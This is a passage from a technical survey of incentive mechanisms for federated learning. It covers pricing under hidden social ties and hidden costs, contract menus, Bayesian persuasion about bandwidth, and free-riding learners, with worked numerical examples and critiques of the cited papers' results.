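The prices in the last section depend on every tie in the network, but a server will rarely know all the ties. Candogan and colleagues assume that the seller and all the buyers know the network, and leave incomplete information to future research. Nie and colleagues study that case in the second half of their paper, where the server still moves first but neither it nor the learners know who influences whom.

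To focus on this gap, Nie and colleagues let learners differ only in k, the number of others who influence them, and l, the number of others they influence. All learners have a = 1, b = 1/2 and the same cost c, and every tie has the same strength γ. Below, a learner's "influencers" are the k people whose participation encourages that learner.

Each learner knows its own k. Everybody else knows only how common each value of k is, perhaps from past data. The mean of k is k̄ and its variance is σ². The mean of l is also k̄, because every tie has one learner at each end.

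### What a learner expects of its influencers

A learner's benefit from its ties depends on how much its influencers take part, which it can't see. It therefore multiplies their number, k, by the average participation it expects from each, A. Its expected payoff is

(1 + r − c)·x − x²/2 + γkA·x

and its best response is

x = 1 + r − c + γkA

Working out A takes some care, because influencers are not a random sample of all learners. Suppose half of all learners influence one person each and the other half influence three. Three quarters of the ties then start from the second half, so an influencer is three times as likely to come from there. With a uniform price this makes no difference. A learner's participation depends on its k and not on its l, and the model assumes that the two are independent. The average influencer therefore does as much as the average learner. Averaging the best response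 over all learners gives A = 1 + r − c + γk̄A, so

A = (1 + r − c)/(1 − γk̄)

and a learner with k influencers chooses

x(k) = (1 + r − c)·(1 + γk/(1 − γk̄))

This is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because the participation that learners expect of each other is right on average.

Nie and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium if γk^max < 1, where k^max is the largest number of influencers anybody has. This condition is the earlier limit on the total strength of a learner's ties, applied to the most susceptible learner. It is very restrictive when a few people have far more contacts than the rest. In the Facebook network that Wang and colleagues use, the best-connected person has 1,045 contacts and the average person about 44. If every contact is an influencer, γ must be below 1/1,045, and ties then raise average participation by less than 5%.

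The condition is stricter than necessary, though. Learners in this game respond to an average, so γk̄ < 1 is enough for a single equilibrium. On the Facebook network, γ could then be almost 1/44. But the weaker condition is enough only as long as learners never find out what their own friends are doing. Once they respond to particular friends, they could again encourage one another endlessly.

### One price from a mean and a variance

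A server that can't tell learners apart has to offer them all the same price. On average they do A, but those with more influencers do more, and the variance of their participation is γ²σ²A². This unevenness costs the server something, because each further unit from the same learner is worth less to it. Its expected profit per learner is

(μs + 1 − c)·A − (1 − γk̄ + μt + μtγ²σ²)·A²

Finding the best A and converting it back into a price gives

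r = c − 1 + (μs + 1 − c)(1 − γk̄) / (2(1 − γk̄ + μt + μtγ²σ²))

The price falls as the mean or variance of the number of influencers rises. If t is zero, the price is (μs − 1 + c)/2 regardless of the ties between learners, as under complete information.

The formula contains nothing about any individual learner. The mean and variance of k already determine the best single price for a large group, so a server that had to post one would gain nothing from learning everyone's k.

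Suppose c = 2, μs = 5, μt = 0.5 and γ = 0.4. Half of the learners have no influencers and half have two, while each learner influences exactly one other. The mean and the variance are then both 1, and the price is

r = 1 + (4 × 0.6)/(2 × 1.18) = 2.02

Learners without influencers choose a participation level of 1.02, and those with two choose 2.37. The server earns 3.39 per learner. If every learner had one influencer, the price would be 2.09 and the server would earn 3.64 per learner.

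### What better information is worth

Now suppose the server can see each learner's number of ties and offer individual prices. The table compares the two situations, with payoffs and profit averaged per learner.

| | Server knows only the distribution | Server sees each learner's number |
|---|---|---|
| Price with no influencers | 2.02 | 2.61 |
| Price with two influencers | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| Participation with no influencers | 1.02 | 1.61 |
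| Participation with two influencers | 2.37 | 2.11 |
| Payoff with no influencers | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| Payoff with two influencers | 2.82 | 2.23 |
| Average payoff of all learners | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| Server's profit | 3.39 | 3.73 |

The server's profit rises by 10%. As under complete information, the server pays more to learners with more influence and less to those who are more susceptible to it. Nie and colleagues give the example of drivers on central roads, who should earn more because their reports are useful to many others.

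The server could also know the whole graph. Networks with the same numbers of ties can differ in which learners those ties connect. For example, in one network of eight learners, four have no influencers. Two of these four influence C, and the other two influence D. C influences E, D influences F, and E and F influence each other. C, D, E and F each have two influencers, but the influencers of E and F are more active.

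If the learners respond to what their influencers actually do, the server earns 3.32 per learner with a uniform price and 3.72 with the prices in the right-hand column of the table. If it knew the whole graph, it would pay C and D 1.77, pay E and F 1.49, and earn 3.73. Nearly all of the gain comes from counting ties, which is much less intrusive than recording whom they connect. Knowing the whole graph would help more in a network where some learners influence very influential people and others influence people with no followers.

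The server would gain far more from take-it-or-leave-it offers that set both an amount of work and a price. *Targeting in social networks with anonymized information* (2020) uses almost the same payoff function for a seller who offers each customer a quantity at a price that takes the customer's entire surplus. In the example with two types of learner, a server that knew how many ties each learner had and made such offers would earn 7.14 per learner, almost twice as much as with individual prices per unit.

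### Which learners would reveal their ties

When the server can see how many influencers each learner has, learners with none gain 0.78 and those with two lose 0.59. The average learner gains slightly because total participation goes up. Keeping ties secret has the same effect here as banning individual prices, and it leaves both the server and the learners as a group worse off. *Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* finds that such a ban harms both the firm and consumers when the more central group values the product less and the effects between people are strong enough. *An incentive mechanism design for socially aware crowdsensing services with incomplete information* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2019) also reports gains for both the provider and users from a game of this kind. One of its examples is a health app whose users benefit from what their friends and relatives share about food,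 exercise and medicine.

The server can't rely on learners to report truthfully how many influencers they have. A learner with two influencers could claim to have none, collect 2.61 per unit instead of 1.62, and raise its payoff from 2.23 to 4.82. If every learner claimed to have none and the server believed them, its profit would fall to 2.22 per learner, below the 3.39 it earns without asking.

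Watching what learners do is more promising. At the uniform price, those with two influencers take part more than twice as much as the others, so a single period would be enough to identify them. But a learner who expected the server to use this against it could hold back. By choosing 1.02 in the first period, it would lose 0.92 then but gain 2.59 from the higher price in the next. Real learners also differ in how much they enjoy taking part, so the server might mistake a keen learner for a susceptible one. The server also can't tell from a learner's own participation how many others it influences.

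A referral bonus could reveal that second number. In *Pricing and Referrals in Diffusion on Networks* (2015), people decide whether to adopt a product early and earn rewards for bringing in their friends. If the reward is high enough, everyone with more than a certain number of friends adopts early. Some of those with the fewest friends wait, since nobody would be left to refer if everyone joined at once. People's own choices separate those with many friends from those with few, so the seller needs to know only how common each number of friends is.

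Such a bonus would let the server pay influential learners more without a record of their friendships. It wouldn't lower the price for susceptible learners, and it would achieve nothing in the example above, because every learner influences exactly one other.

### The value of ties in the simulations

Nie and colleagues simulated 100 learners with an average of 20 influencers each and a variance of 10. They set γ to 0.01, μs to 200, μt to 0.5 and c to 15. As the average number of influencers rose, the price fell, while the server's profit and the learners' payoffs increased. The formula gives a price of 76 without ties and 71.21 with an average of 20, and the server's profit is 15% higher with ties. When the learners' cost rose, the server raised its price, but both sides still did worse. The server covers about 69% of any increase in cost, according to the formula.

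Setting the variance to zero barely changes the uniform price, from 71.21 to 71.23. Any loss from not seeing the ties comes from the server being unable to offer different prices, not from choosing the wrong uniform price.

Individual prices would vary noticeably. Each additional influencer lowers a learner's price by 0.48, and each additional person the learner influences raises it by 0.24. A learner who influences 25 people and has 15 influencers would get 74.8 per unit, while one who influences 15 and has 25 influencers would get 67.6. Yet the server's profit per learner would rise only from 6,650.5 to 6,654.8, or by 0.06%.

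The gain was 10% in the earlier example because learners differed much more there. Two influencers more than doubled a learner's participation in that example, whereas with γ = 0.01, three more influencers increase it by only about 3% of the average. Nie and colleagues correctly conclude that information about the social structure helps the server earn more, but with their parameters the gain would hardly pay for collecting the data.

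Their results also show that the gap between uniform and individual prices widens with the variance and disappears when the variance is zero. The equations imply that when there is variance, individual prices slightly increase the learners' total payoff. This contradicts the paper's claim that individual prices reduce it because the server can exploit the differences between learners. With individual prices, the average payoff is 2,558.9 when the variance is zero and 2,560.8 when it is 10. As in the worked example, the learners who benefit gain slightly more than the others lose.

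Whether real ties run in both directions is more important. Nie and colleagues assume in the first half of their paper that influence is always mutual. In the second half, they treat k and l as independent, so somebody with many influencers is no more likely than anyone else to influence many people. Friendship is usually closer to the mutual case.

This can determine whether the server should collect data on ties. If t is zero in the worked example, individual prices raise the profit from 6.67 to 7.14. If half of the learners had no ties and the other half had two mutual ones, individual prices would add nothing, because the best price would be the same for everybody. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* also finds a case in which a seller who can set individual prices would charge everyone the same. With μt at 0.5, knowing the mutual ties would again be worth about a tenth of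 the profit, because the server would want to spread the work more evenly.

### Friends as a privacy risk

The incomplete-information part of *Friend-as-Learner* is harder to assess because Tariq and colleagues don't specify whether the ties, the costs or both are private, and they give no formula for the price. *Learner Referral for Cost-Effective Federated Learning Over Hierarchical IoT Networks* criticizes earlier social designs, evidently including this one, for assuming that the server knows every device in its area. In that case, the server would know who the learners are but lack information about their characteristics.

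The later paper *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks* (Lin and Wang, 2025) uses the same type of random network as *Friend-as-Learner* to study a different problem, in which social ties make participants lose more privacy. Friends have similar habits and relatives share genes, so one person's data can reveal something about another. If a friend adds little noise to their updates, you lose some privacy too.

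The participation level here is the privacy budget ρ, where a larger ρ means less noise. The server pays r per unit. A learner's total exposure is

s = ρ + αR

where R is a weighted sum of everyone else's privacy budgets and α determines how much they matter. Friends have the most weight, friends of friends less, and so on for up to five steps in the experiments. The learner's privacy cost is a·s² + b·s, so its best response is

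ρ = (r − b)/(2a) − αR

In the model of Nie and colleagues, a learner does more when its friends do more, but here it does less because each additional unit of exposure costs more than the last. Suppose a learner on its own would choose ρ = 1, α is 0.1 and the weights of the others add up to 2. If all learners are alike, each settles at 1/1.2 = 0.83, and the server would have to raise the price to bring them back to 1.

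Learners can't see each other's privacy budgets during training, so Lin and Wang give each learner an estimate of R divided by the number of learners. The procedure starts with arbitrary estimates, calculates every learner's best response and the server's best price, and uses the results to update the estimates. It repeats these steps until the estimates change by less than 0.001. Lin and Wang prove that the procedure reaches a single solution if α times an upper limit on the weights is below 1. This condition again limits the total influence on any learner. In their experiments, the estimates settled within 15 repetitions.

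The procedure needs the full list of ties and every learner's cost coefficients, although Lin and Wang describe it as a remedy for incomplete network information. When it finishes, each estimate matches the true R, so it computes the equilibrium under complete information. It only removes the need for learners to observe each other's choices. In the game of Nie and colleagues, everyone uses the same average and nobody needs the graph.

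The two models also differ in what counts as being well connected. Lin and Wang scale the weights of each learner's direct ties to add up to 1. A learner with forty friends is then about as exposed to influence as one with two, if their friends behave alike. A server would therefore gain almost nothing from knowing only how many ties each learner has.

Lin and Wang tested their mechanism on five image datasets, with 20 to 80 learners. They mainly compared it with learners who ignore what their friends reveal and therefore add less noise. Those learners' models were slightly more accurate, by at most 1.2 percentage points with 20 learners. On unevenly spread CIFAR-10 photos, the two approaches were almost equally accurate, at 62.44% and 62.42%, while a fixed privacy budget for everybody gave 59.84%.

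They also report the lowest costs for the server and the highest welfare for learners. The lower cost is surprising because, if learners are identical, those who worry about their friends' exposure need a higher price for the same ρ. The saving must come from differences between the learners or from how the server set the price in the comparison.

Welfare rises because learners take their friends' exposure into account. In the example above, with a price of 1, a = 1/2 and b = 0, learners who ignore it choose ρ = 1 and get a payoff of 0.28 before subtracting computing costs, while those who consider it get 0.33. The best possible payoff is 0.35, at ρ = 0.69. Better estimates don't close this gap, because a learner considers how much its friends expose it but ignores how much it exposes them. This contradicts Lin and Wang's argument that welfare approaches the best possible level as the estimates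 become exact.

The simulated networks are also dense. Each possible tie exists with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so with 80 learners the average learner has about 40 direct ties. Each learner's friends are close to a cross-section of the whole group, so a single average for all learners might have worked nearly as well as a separate estimate for each. Individual estimates would matter more in a sparse network, where one careless friend can account for most of a learner's exposure.

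## What if learners' costs are private?

Hidden friendships reduce the server's profit by at most about a tenth in the examples above. Hidden costs are harder to deal with, because a learner with low costs has a good reason not to reveal them. The usual remedy is a menu of contracts, from which each learner picks a job with a fixed payment. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, contract theory is the most common approach in federated systems with a central server.

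A menu must leave each type of learner at least as well off with its own offer as it would be by staying out, which economists call individual rationality. Each type must also do at least as well with its own offer as with any other type's, which they call incentive compatibility. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (2019) describes an early menu of this kind, which pairs processor speeds with payments for learners who need different amounts of energy to work at the same speed.

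### Two kinds of learner

Suppose each unit of work is worth 4 to the server, and doing x units costs a learner θx²/2. Half of the learners have θ = 1 (low cost) and the other half have θ = 2 (high cost).

A server that knows each learner's θ can make take-it-or-leave-it offers that just cover the learners' costs. It offers each low-cost learner 8 for four units and each high-cost learner 4 for two units. It earns 8 from each low-cost learner and 4 from each high-cost learner, or 6 on average.

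If the server can't tell the learners apart and lets them choose between the two offers, they all take the smaller job. Low-cost learners make a profit of 2 on it and nothing on the larger one. The server could raise the payment for the larger job to 10, so that low-cost learners would make a profit of 2 on either job. If they then choose the larger one, the server earns 5 on average.

The server can do better by making the smaller job less tempting to low-cost learners. The best menu offers 1.78 for 1.33 units and 8.89 for four units. Compared with the previous menu, the server earns 0.44 less from each high-cost learner but pays each low-cost learner 1.11 less, so its average profit rises to 5.33. Each low-cost learner still makes a profit of 0.89, called information rent, because the server can't see learners' costs.

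| | Server knows θ | Best menu | Price of 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by low-cost learners | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Work by high-cost learners | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Profit of low-cost learners | 0 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Profit of high-cost learners | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Server's average profit | 6 | 5.33 | 3 |

The last column shows the best per-unit price. At a price of p, a learner works p/θ units and the server earns (4 − p)p/θ, which is highest at p = 2 for either type, so a server that posts a per-unit price would gain nothing from knowing θ. Not knowing the costs reduces the server's profit by 0.67, while using a per-unit price, which the learners prefer, reduces it by 3.

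The server can recover half of that loss with a slightly more complex price. If it pays 3 per unit, but only for work beyond the first 0.75 units, it earns 4.5 on average.

The example depends on each extra unit of work costing a learner more than the last. Suppose instead that every unit costs θ and a learner can do at most one unit. A server that knows θ can pay each learner exactly θ per unit and earn 2.5 on average. A server that doesn't know θ can earn 2 by paying everyone 2 per unit. No menu does better, so the whole loss of 0.5 comes from not knowing θ rather than from using a single price.

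The server must also be able to measure the work and refuse any amount that isn't on the menu, and learners must not team up. Three high-cost learners could do 1.33 units each and hand in the total as the work of one low-cost learner. Together they would receive 8.89 instead of 5.33. This would be especially easy for friends to arrange. Zeng and colleagues list resistance to collusion as a separate property because a menu can stop any one learner from gaining by lying and still fail against a group.

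The best menu also gives the server less data from high-cost learners. If nine learners in ten had low costs, the smaller job would shrink to 0.36 units, because the rent it creates would go to so many people. This menu treats everyone's work as interchangeable, so data from the owner of the village phone would hardly be represented in the model. In the game of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, the server sometimes pays costlier learners a higher price because it needs their data for an unbiased model.

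### Cost and delay together

Learners can have more than one private characteristic. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information*, Ding, Fang and Huang (2020) let them differ in the cost of using one training example, θ, and the time they need to send an update, t. The server sets one deadline for all learners and offers a menu of jobs, each with a number of examples and a payment. Learners who miss the deadline get nothing. A later deadline allows slower learners to take part but leaves time for fewer rounds.

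The server wants to keep the sum of the model's error and its payments low. If it recruits only one type of learner, the lowest sum it can reach is

γ₁t/T + 1.89·(γ₁²γ₂θ)^(1/3)

T is the total training time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights of the error and the payments. The formula combines two characteristics of each learner into one ranking. With T = 10, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.001, a learner with θ = 1 and t = 5 gives 0.69, while one with θ = 8 and t = 1 gives 0.48. The server prefers the second learner, although its data costs eight times as much, because it can complete ten rounds in the total time while the first can complete only two.

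Ding and colleagues compare three levels of information:

- With complete information, the server knows every learner's type.
- With weakly incomplete information, it knows how many learners there are of each type, but not who they are.
- With strongly incomplete information, it knows only the total number of learners and the probability of each type.

They prove that the server pays nothing extra at the second level but does at the third. In the example above, a server that knew half of the learners had low costs would still pay a rent. Their server avoids this at the second level because its learners have a constant cost per example and similar data, so it can buy everything from one type. Once it has set the deadline, it picks the cheapest learners who can meet it and pays exactly their cost. Learners with higher costs refuse, and those with lower costs are too slow to get paid, so no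 one can profit from posing as another type.

But the server needs to know how many learners there are to divide up the work. If it wants 1,000 examples per round from ten learners, it can ask each for 100. If it knows only the probabilities, seven or thirteen might turn up, or none. The chance of having too few learners helps explain another of their results, that under strongly incomplete information the learners with the lowest cost and delay are not always the best ones to target.

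A later overview, *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* (2023), reports maximum cost reductions of 34% to 37% compared with three other schemes. The finding that weakly incomplete information does no harm is less robust than these figures suggest. If the model needs photos from both the city and the village, the server has to buy from several types of learner at once, and the cheaper types can again pose as the more expensive ones.

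### Paying more for the early rounds

Menus can also specify when learners join. *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that neural networks have critical learning periods, early rounds in which missing or poor data does damage that later training doesn't repair. The server measures how steeply the learners' updates reduce the error, and treats the period as critical as long as this measure rises by at least 1% from one round to the next.

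Each offer consists of an amount of effort, a joining round and a reward. The reward is a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to effort times capability, where capability is the learner's private type. Only during the critical period, the server multiplies the bonus in round t by 1 + ϑ/ln(2t), where ϑ sets the size of the extra payment. The server can't see capability, but it must be able to measure the product of effort and capability, for example from results.

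In simulations where the server knew only how common each type was, this menu earned the server up to 7.2% more than a menu that ignored timing, and 23.1% more than a per-unit price. The gain over a per-unit price is much smaller than the 78% gain in the example with two kinds of learner, but in the same direction.

Strangely, full information sometimes made the server worse off. With a budget of 30 per round, its payoff was 266 when it knew every learner's type and 311 when it didn't. With a budget of 60, the payoffs were 375 and 312. A server that chooses well can't do worse by knowing more, because it could still offer the menu it would have offered without the information.

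The salary is probably the cause of this. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a learner's time costs it three times its salary, so every unit of salary leaves the learner two units worse off. A server that knew all types should therefore pay no salary, which would save money and leave the learners better off. In the paper, the server instead raises the salary until the learners have no profit left, and a small budget then buys little.

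They also trained image classifiers with ten simulated learners, some with more data, and more varied data, than others. With their menu, the model reached the target accuracy in 20 rounds instead of about 61. That is about three times as fast, an improvement of about 200%, though the abstract gives 300%. Because the simulated learners responded to the bonus as the theory predicts, the test is evidence that getting good data early helps, but not that the bonus would attract it.

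Nguyen and colleagues point out that a longer menu reveals more about each learner, because choosing an offer discloses the learner's type. This matters when the server hires the same learners again. In the example with two kinds of learner, those who take the larger job reveal that their costs are low, so next time the server can offer them 8 for four units and leave them no profit. If they take the smaller job instead, they make the same profit of 0.89 now, and the server then treats them as high-cost learners and offers them 4 for two units, which gives them a profit of 2. The menu works over several jobs only if the server commits not to use what it learns.

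### Making the truth pay

The server could ask learners for their costs instead of posting a menu. If it reimbursed the costs they reported, low-cost learners would claim to have high costs and make a profit of 2. But it could promise 8.89 for four units to anyone who reports low costs, and 1.78 for 1.33 units to anyone who reports high ones. These are the same offers as in the menu, and learners no longer gain by lying. By a general theorem called the revelation principle, the server never needs anything more complicated than one offer per type, designed so that each learner does best by reporting honestly.

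*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the principle to companies that pool their data and receive a model in return. If the coordinator knows every company's costs, it gives them all the best model and asks each for as much data as it is willing to contribute. If the coordinator doesn't know the costs, a company with low costs could claim high ones, contribute little and get the same model. The coordinator can prevent this by giving a less accurate model to companies that contribute less. Companies can also train alone, and those with low costs would get the best results from doing so, so the coordinator has to offer them more to keep them in.

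Some private characteristics affect behaviour that the server can't check afterwards. In *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, Hong and Duan (2023) study learners who add noise to their updates for privacy. Everyone shares the harm to the model, but only the learner who adds the noise gets the extra privacy, so learners add too much. There is no limit to how much higher their combined cost can be than the minimum possible.

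The server can't see how much noise is in an update, but noisier updates tend to lie further from the average. It therefore charges each learner in proportion to

(own update − average update)²

On average, the charge rises with the variance of the learner's noise. The server returns the expected proceeds to the learners in equal shares, so the scheme should break even over time. With the right rate for each learner, everyone chooses the amount of noise that is best for the group.

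To set the rates, the server asks each learner how much they care about privacy. It adds a reward that depends on how plausible the reports are as a whole. Hong and Duan multiply this reward by the probability that the number of learners who care little about privacy would match the number reported. Suppose there are ten learners, and each has a 30% chance of caring little. The probability that exactly three do is 27%, and the probability that exactly seven do is 0.9%. If all ten swapped their answers, and the number who reported caring little went from three to seven, the reward would fall by 97%.

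This protects well against everybody lying, but an equilibrium also requires that nobody gain by lying alone. With 100 learners, as in Hong and Duan's simulation, one false report would typically change the probability by only a few percent. Their proof compares the cases where everyone tells the truth, everyone lies or everyone gives the same answer, none of which has a single liar. The reward formula also divides by zero when both types are equally common, which is where Hong and Duan report the largest savings. In that case, swapping all the answers would leave the expected number of reports of each kind unchanged, so the server could not detect it.

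The charge also relies on the assumption that updates differ only because of noise. In the photo example, the village phone's weight is three times as far from the average as each city phone's. Even without noise, the village owner would pay nine times as much as each city owner for having unusual photos.

### Finding the price by trial

A server that hires learners repeatedly can try different payments and observe how the learners respond. *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from experience which actions lead to good results. In each round, learners share a fixed pool of money, as in the game of Cao and colleagues. The network takes the payments and contributions from the last few rounds as input and sets the size of the next pool.

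In the simulations, the learned payments matched the equilibrium that Zhan and colleagues had calculated with full information. The learners found their own strategies beforehand by playing against each other in a simulated environment. Building such a simulator requires a good idea of the learners' costs, which the server is assumed not to know.

If the theory is right, the server hardly needs a neural network, because the total data from a given group of learners is proportional to the pool. A server that gets 15 units for a pool of 100 can expect 30 for 200, so one round is enough to find the best pool. Learning by trial is more useful where the theory is wrong, for instance because learners run out of data or don't respond to payments as it predicts.

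*Trade Privacy for Utility* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) lets both the server and the learners adjust their strategies as they trade. The server tries different payments for adding less noise, and learners try different amounts of noise. Each side gradually shifts towards whatever has worked best, and changes its behaviour faster when it is doing worse than its own average. This is meant to avoid contract menus, which require the server to know exactly how common each attitude to privacy is. Those proportions can change with every task, because the same person may care more about the privacy of medical photos than of bird pictures. But the server's learning rule uses the amount of noise each learner added last time, which Hong and Duan assume the server can't see.

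### When learners don't know their own costs

Learners may lack information too. The energy needed to send an update depends on the bandwidth the server assigns, which learners may not know when they decide whether to join. *DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) models this uncertainty together with computing power that only the learner knows. In this model, learners arrive one at a time, the server offers each a reward, and those who join send an update that the server uses immediately.

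The server decides in advance what it will tell learners about the bandwidth. This is Bayesian persuasion, in which one side commits to a rule for revealing what it knows and the other side, knowing the rule, draws its own conclusions. Xin and colleagues use the cost function

(1 − θ)²·(1.2 − μ)²

in their simulations, where θ is the learner's computing power and μ is the bandwidth it expects. Both range from 0.1 to 0.9.

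Suppose a learner with θ = 0.5 is offered a reward of 0.0625, and the bandwidth is 0.1 on half of all days (slow) and 0.9 on the rest (fast). If the server reveals nothing, the learner expects a bandwidth of 0.5. Its cost would then be 0.1225, which is more than the reward, so it stays out. If the server always tells the truth, the learner joins only on fast days. But the server can also announce "fast" on all fast days and a third of the slow ones. The learner then knows the announcement is true three times out of four, so when it hears "fast" it expects a bandwidth of 0.7. At that bandwidth its cost equals the reward, so it joins on 67% of days instead of 50%.

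The learner loses money. Its cost is 0.0225 when the bandwidth is 0.9 and 0.3025 when it is 0.1, so it averages 0.0925 on the days the learner joins. Xin and colleagues calculate the cost at the average bandwidth, but the learner should care about the average cost. A learner that used the average cost would join only if the server announced "fast" on at most a sixth of the slow days. Persuasion would still work, but participation would rise to 58% instead of 67%.

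To learn about computing power, the server records how often learners accept. Each combination of reward and announcement attracts learners above a certain level of computing power. For each level, the server takes the share of learners who joined and adds

√(ln N / 2n)

where N is the total number of learners and n is how often the server has tried that level. With N = 1,000, six acceptances in ten trials give an estimate of 1.19, and 600 in 1,000 give 0.66. The first number is impossible as a share, but is meant as an upper confidence bound, a deliberately optimistic guess that makes the server try options it knows little about.

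In DaringFed, the guess has the opposite effect. The server chooses the combination with the lowest expected payments, and these rise with the number of learners it expects to join, so a combination with few trials looks expensive. The formula for the server's goal also treats the value of the finished model as fixed. Taken literally, that goal would be best met by a reward so low that nobody accepted it. Counting the value of each update would solve both problems.

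Xin and colleagues also prove that the server's cost is at most 2ξ above the minimum, where ξ is the step between the rewards it can try. In their simulations ξ = 0.01, so the limit is 0.02. The limit doesn't depend on the number of trials, so it can only cover the loss from trying rewards in steps, not the loss while the server learns from the trials.

They tested the mechanism on four sets of images, with one learner arriving in each of 2,000 time slots. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

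| Data | With neither rule | With a fixed reward | Without announcements | DaringFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 43.05 | 60.35 | 57.41 | 64.41 |
| MNIST | 83.35 | 86.93 | 87.56 | 88.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.73 | 34.48 | 34.27 | 34.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 67.18 | 68.14 | 68.65 | 69.11 |

The paper reports that DaringFed improves accuracy and speed of convergence by 16.99%. This number is the average relative gain in accuracy over the version with neither rule, and most of it comes from FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Without FEMNIST, the average is 6.1%. On the other three datasets, announcements add less than one percentage point if the server already adjusts its rewards. The paper compares DaringFed only with reduced versions of the same mechanism, so the results don't show how it would do against a contract menu.

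Xin and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to keeping out learners with little computing power or bandwidth. In a real system, these would often be people with cheap phones or poor connections, whose data the model may need.

The other headline figure, an improvement of up to 12.6% in the server's payoff, comes from simulated data with the cost function above. It is the best result over many combinations of reward and bandwidth. About two thirds of the simulated learners have a computing power above 0.8 on a scale that ends at 0.9, so weak devices are rare.

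### What the server has to know in advance

None of these methods starts from nothing.

| Method | What the server needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Menu for two kinds of learner | The possible costs and how common each is | Who has which cost |
| Ding and colleagues | The number of learners of each type, or the probabilities | Who has which cost and delay |
| Nguyen and colleagues | How common each level of capability is | Each learner's capability |
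| Hong and Duan | How common each attitude to privacy is, and how noise affects the model | The noise in each update |
| Zhan and colleagues | Past contributions, and a realistic simulator for training the learners | Each learner's current cost |
| *Trade Privacy for Utility* | The noise each learner added last time | How common each attitude to privacy is |
| Xin and colleagues | The cost function and the range of bandwidths | How common each level of computing power is |

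The server loses more by misjudging learners' costs than by misjudging how many learners have each cost. Suppose it designs its menu for equal numbers of low-cost and high-cost learners, but 90% turn out to have low costs. It earns 6.76 on average, only 7% less than with the best menu for that mix. But if θ is 2.2 for high-cost learners instead of 2, the smaller job costs them 1.96 and pays 1.78, so they all refuse it, and the server's profit falls from 5.33 to 3.56. If the server instead paid a price of 2 per unit, the same learners would work a little less, and the profit would fall from 3 to 2.91.

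## Do the results hold outside the model?

A server can also misjudge the ties between learners, and the loss depends heavily on whether it overestimates or underestimates them. This example uses the incomplete-information game of Nie and colleagues with c = 2, μs = 5, μt = 0.5 and identical learners. The combined strength of each learner's ties is γk̄. A server that believes this is 0.4 offers a price of 2.09. The table shows the result at this price if learners know the true strength and the server doesn't.

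| True tie strength | Participation | Best participation | Server's profit per learner | Best possible profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 3.04 | 3.08 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2.73 | 2.22 | 4.21 | 4.44 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5.45 | 2.86 | 0.99 | 5.71 | 83% |

At a price of 2.09, each learner's participation is 1.09/(1 − γk̄). The ties multiply 1.09 by 1.25 if their strength is 0.2, by 1.67 if it is 0.4 and by 5 if it is 0.8, because learners who do more encourage others to do more. The loss also grows with the square of the gap between actual and best participation. In the last row, the server has promised to pay for almost twice the best amount of work, and by its payoff formula every unit beyond the fifth lowers its payoff.

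Overestimating the ties is safer than underestimating them. A server that assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.4 offers 1.57 and loses 23% of the attainable profit. If both values seem equally likely, it should offer 1.65, which loses 16% if the true value is 0.4 and 2% if it is 0.8. It could also keep the price at 2.09 but buy at most 1.82 units from each learner, which would limit the loss in the last row to 36%.

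The 83% figure holds only if learners work out the equilibrium immediately. If they expected each other to do 1.82, as the server expects, they would choose 2.55 and the server would lose 27%. They would then notice that others were doing more than expected and gradually move towards 5.45, which would give the server time to cut the price.

### Paid for doing nothing

The pricing games also assume that the server can see what it is buying, but it receives only a list of weights from each learner. A learner can send back the model it was given without training it, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call plain free-riding. The server can catch this by comparing the returned model with the one it sent, so a more careful free-rider adds a little random noise. A free-rider can also take the difference between the last two models it received and pass this off as its own update, which then points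 in the direction honest learners have just moved the model.

Paying per claimed unit fails when learners can claim work they don't do. In Sarikaya and Ercetin's game, a learner that supplies five units of power at a price of 5 receives 25 and keeps 12.5. If it claims five units and supplies none, it keeps all 25, and it would earn even more by claiming its maximum. Free-riding earns more than working at every price above zero, so the server gets no work whatever it offers. By backward induction, its best price is zero and nobody trains. Because the server in this game pays for speed, free-riders would even look like the best learners, since they finish at once.

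The finished model may not reveal that some participants were free-riders. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves that training can still converge to the model of the honest participants. In the photo example, suppose the village phone returns whatever weight it receives. Starting from 0, the average moves to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.197, and settles at the city phones' 0.2. Training looks normal, but the server has paid for village photos that were never used to train the model.

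*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about schemes that pay according to the amount of data, accuracy or cost that learners report. Special hardware that certifies which program a device has run could help, but it may be impractical for phones and sensors. It would also certify a device that ran the right program on worthless data, such as a few examples copied many times to make a small dataset look large. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates this copying with one cheat among five learners and looks for outliers in the learners' updates. The method is less reliable early in training, when it sometimes flags an honest learner instead.

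Other learners may do the work but exaggerate the result. The village owner wants a weight of 1.0, and the average of honest updates is 0.4. If the village phone returns 3.4 instead of 1.0, the average becomes 1.0. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) derive a payment rule that provably removes the incentive to exaggerate when learners send a single training step at a time.

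### Testing updates before paying

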